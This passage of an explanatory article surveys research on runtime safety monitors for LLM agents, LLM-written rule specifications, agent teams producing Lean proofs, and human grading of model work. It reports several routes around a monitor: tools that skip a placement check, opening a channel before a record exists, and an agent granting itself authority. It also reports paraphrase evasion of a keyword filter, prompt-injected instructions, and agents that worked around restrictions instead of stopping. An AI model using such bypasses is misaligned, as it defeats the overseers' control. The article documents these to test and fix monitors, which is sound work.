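Zero successes in nine attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to 30 percent. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variations for each of the two subjects. The full monitor refused no legitimate sequence and missed no attack, which lowers the upper limit on the success rate to about 2 percent for attacks of these types. The variations also exposed a fault that none of the original tests could have revealed. The monitor had refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a channel, because two parts of the program looked up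 the same authority in different ways.

In another experiment, a scripted planner that did not know the rules tried to deliver casualty records as fast as possible. Without the monitor, it delivered every record but broke the rules in 77 percent of 400 runs. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered 85 percent of the records. The monitor refused an action in 308 runs, and the planner found a permitted alternative in 248 of them. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach.

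Those 60 runs do not count as violations because every rule in the framework concerns the past or the present. The monitor therefore ensures safety but not liveness. Kekatos and colleagues give "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" as an example of a requirement the framework cannot express.

A much smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which is tiny by 2026 standards, with 12 runs per condition. When the researchers planted malicious instructions, the model reached a forbidden state in six runs without the monitor and in none with it. When there were no malicious instructions, the monitor still refused an average of 4.6 calls per run, so it slowed down harmless work too.

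### Ways around the monitor

The researchers then looked for ways to reach a forbidden result without triggering a refusal, and found several:

- Three tools, for creating a record, copying one and writing a summary, could put a record somewhere without going through the place check.
- The agent could open a channel to the partner while there was no record to protect, and create the record afterwards.
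- The agent could use a tool to grant itself the authority it needed.

They fixed the first two problems by routing every tool that can place a record through the check, and added a test that tries each one. For the third, the monitor now uses the actor field in each event and ignores any authority the agent has issued to itself. The formulas were already correct, but they protected only the routes where the monitor applied them. An operator who adds a new tool therefore has to repeat the test, even if the rules stay the same.

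An attacker can still easily evade the content part by paraphrasing, because it only looks for words on a fixed list. Kekatos and colleagues suggest replacing it with a trained classifier that has a known error rate.

The framework also covers only one agent. In a multi-agent system, one agent could open the channel and another could create the record. The monitor might still detect the path if both agents' calls went into the same stream, but the experiments did not test this.

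*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests two models in multi-agent auctions in which each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. In 30 auctions per model, the item always went to the bidder that valued it most. One model bid its true value every time, but the other did so only once. A monitor can ensure that bids are valid, but the bidders still choose the amounts.

### Letting a language model write the rules

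Someone must translate written rules into formal logic before a monitor can use them, and few people who know the rules also know formal logic. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) presents genRTEC, a method that uses language models to turn a short description in plain language into a specification that a program can run on a live stream of events.

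The specification uses the *Event Calculus*, a logic for describing how events change facts over time. Once an event makes a fact true, the fact stays true until another event makes it false. The language model writes the rules once, and an ordinary program then applies them. This is faster and cheaper than asking a language model to judge every event.

The running example is a formal debate in which a participant may concede a point. In simplified form, the two rules for this are:

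- The point becomes accepted ← the participant concedes it ∧ the concession is not objectionable.
- The point becomes accepted ← the participant concedes it ∧ nobody objects.

A concession is objectionable if it is proper but comes at the wrong time. Suppose it would be proper from minute 10 to minute 50, but the participant's turn ends at minute 30. A concession at minute 40 is then objectionable, though it still counts if nobody objects.

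A small mistake in the translation can change who has power in the debate. If a model merged the two rules into one that required both conditions, the specification would still run without an error message, but any participant could block a timely concession by objecting.

Kouvaras and colleagues tested genRTEC with several leading models on rules for e-commerce, voting, debate and four other subjects. Compared with specifications written by experts, the results had high predictive accuracy, with no loss of speed. That makes the method useful for a first draft, but the accuracy depends on which events occur in the test data. The merged rule would give wrong answers only when somebody objected to an unobjectionable concession or nobody objected to an objectionable one. If the data included neither case, the faulty specification would get a perfect score. A designer still needs to read the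 rules or test them on cases where similar rules give different answers.

### Large teams with one checkable result

The production cell's result checker accepted assignments from any algorithm, however unreliable. Mathematicians can likewise accept proofs from any source if the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In 2026, teams of AI agents used Lean for two of the largest proofs in mathematics.

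Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Agents running the company's model Claude wrote the proof, which includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that translated this proof into Lean in 24 days.

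Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project with a much larger team, as Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains. These are the three projects:

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
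| Formal starting point | The theorem in one line | 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas | A plan with 108 milestones |

In the first Fermat run, the agents decided how to divide the work. They coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that connects each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts were ready to prove. Each statement had its own file, so the agents did not interfere with each other's work. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements, and proved them.

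Earlier attempts without the platform had failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from the Columbia University laboratory where the platform originated, explains that the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Lean could have rejected any incorrect proof they produced, but they needed better organisation to finish a correct one.

The second run had only two roles, one lead and 999 helpers. The lead was to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents received no other guidance on organising themselves. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

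This team generated only a third as much text as the first team and wrote a much shorter proof. The comparison somewhat overstates the team's efficiency, because it started with 59 intermediate goals and with lemmas from the earlier proof, and deciding what to prove along the way is a large part of the difficulty in such a project.

Axiom's agents also started from a plan. The project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, shows the plan's initial version, which drew on 139 published works. A Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says the system broke the milestones into about 380 small tasks. Axiom has published less than Anthropic about how its agents shared tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the agents decided and how much the staff did.

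### What the proof checker guarantees

Lean guarantees that the final theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how many agents worked on the proof or how they behaved. An agent can waste the team's time by proposing a useless lemma, but no agent can prove a false one. Two agents cannot each use the other's lemma to prove their own, because a Lean proof may use only results that are already established. Even with 1,000 agents, the checker never has to consider the enormous number of ways they could interact.

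A person still has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which is one line about whole numbers. It is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and each needs a definition. If one of these definitions accidentally included extra groups, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians intended.

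The intermediate steps may also differ from the published ones. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers behind it. An important step is to show that certain curves are "modular". The Lean version defines this by matching two lists of numbers, while the main source uses geometric properties. Asher found no formal proof in the code connecting the two definitions. This does not affect Fermat's Last Theorem, but a mathematician wanting to reuse the step would need to know about it.

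Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, reports in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that he compiled the proof himself and that it passed another checking tool. He also notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, but an earlier Lean proof covers every odd prime below 37, so there is no gap. Buzzard thinks that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the result about the theorem, which they already believed, and that people still need a version they can explore and learn from.

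The checker is a program and can have bugs. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny fake proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. It is a good reason to check important results with more than one program, though it does not show that anything is wrong with Anthropic's proof.

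Strict checking can also reveal problems in the original work. Axiom found 34 places where the published proof of the classification needed more than a minor repair. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the finished proof establishes with a different argument. A checker that accepted whatever the literature claimed would have missed these problems.

A correct proof does not show that the agents did nothing harmful while writing it, so Anthropic also monitored their actions in the second Fermat run. Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and another monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. These precautions are sensible because *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Anthropic's agents had often worked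 around restrictions instead of stopping.

### Work that no program can grade

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

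The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. In the Fermat projects, Lean could reject a weak first attempt during the run and the agents could try again as often as necessary, whereas a human grader cannot read thousands of drafts of the same report.

Using another model as the grader may not solve the problem either, because Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A monitor like that of Kekatos and colleagues could stop an agent from sending a confidential report to the wrong reader, but it would let through a report that missed the main finding.
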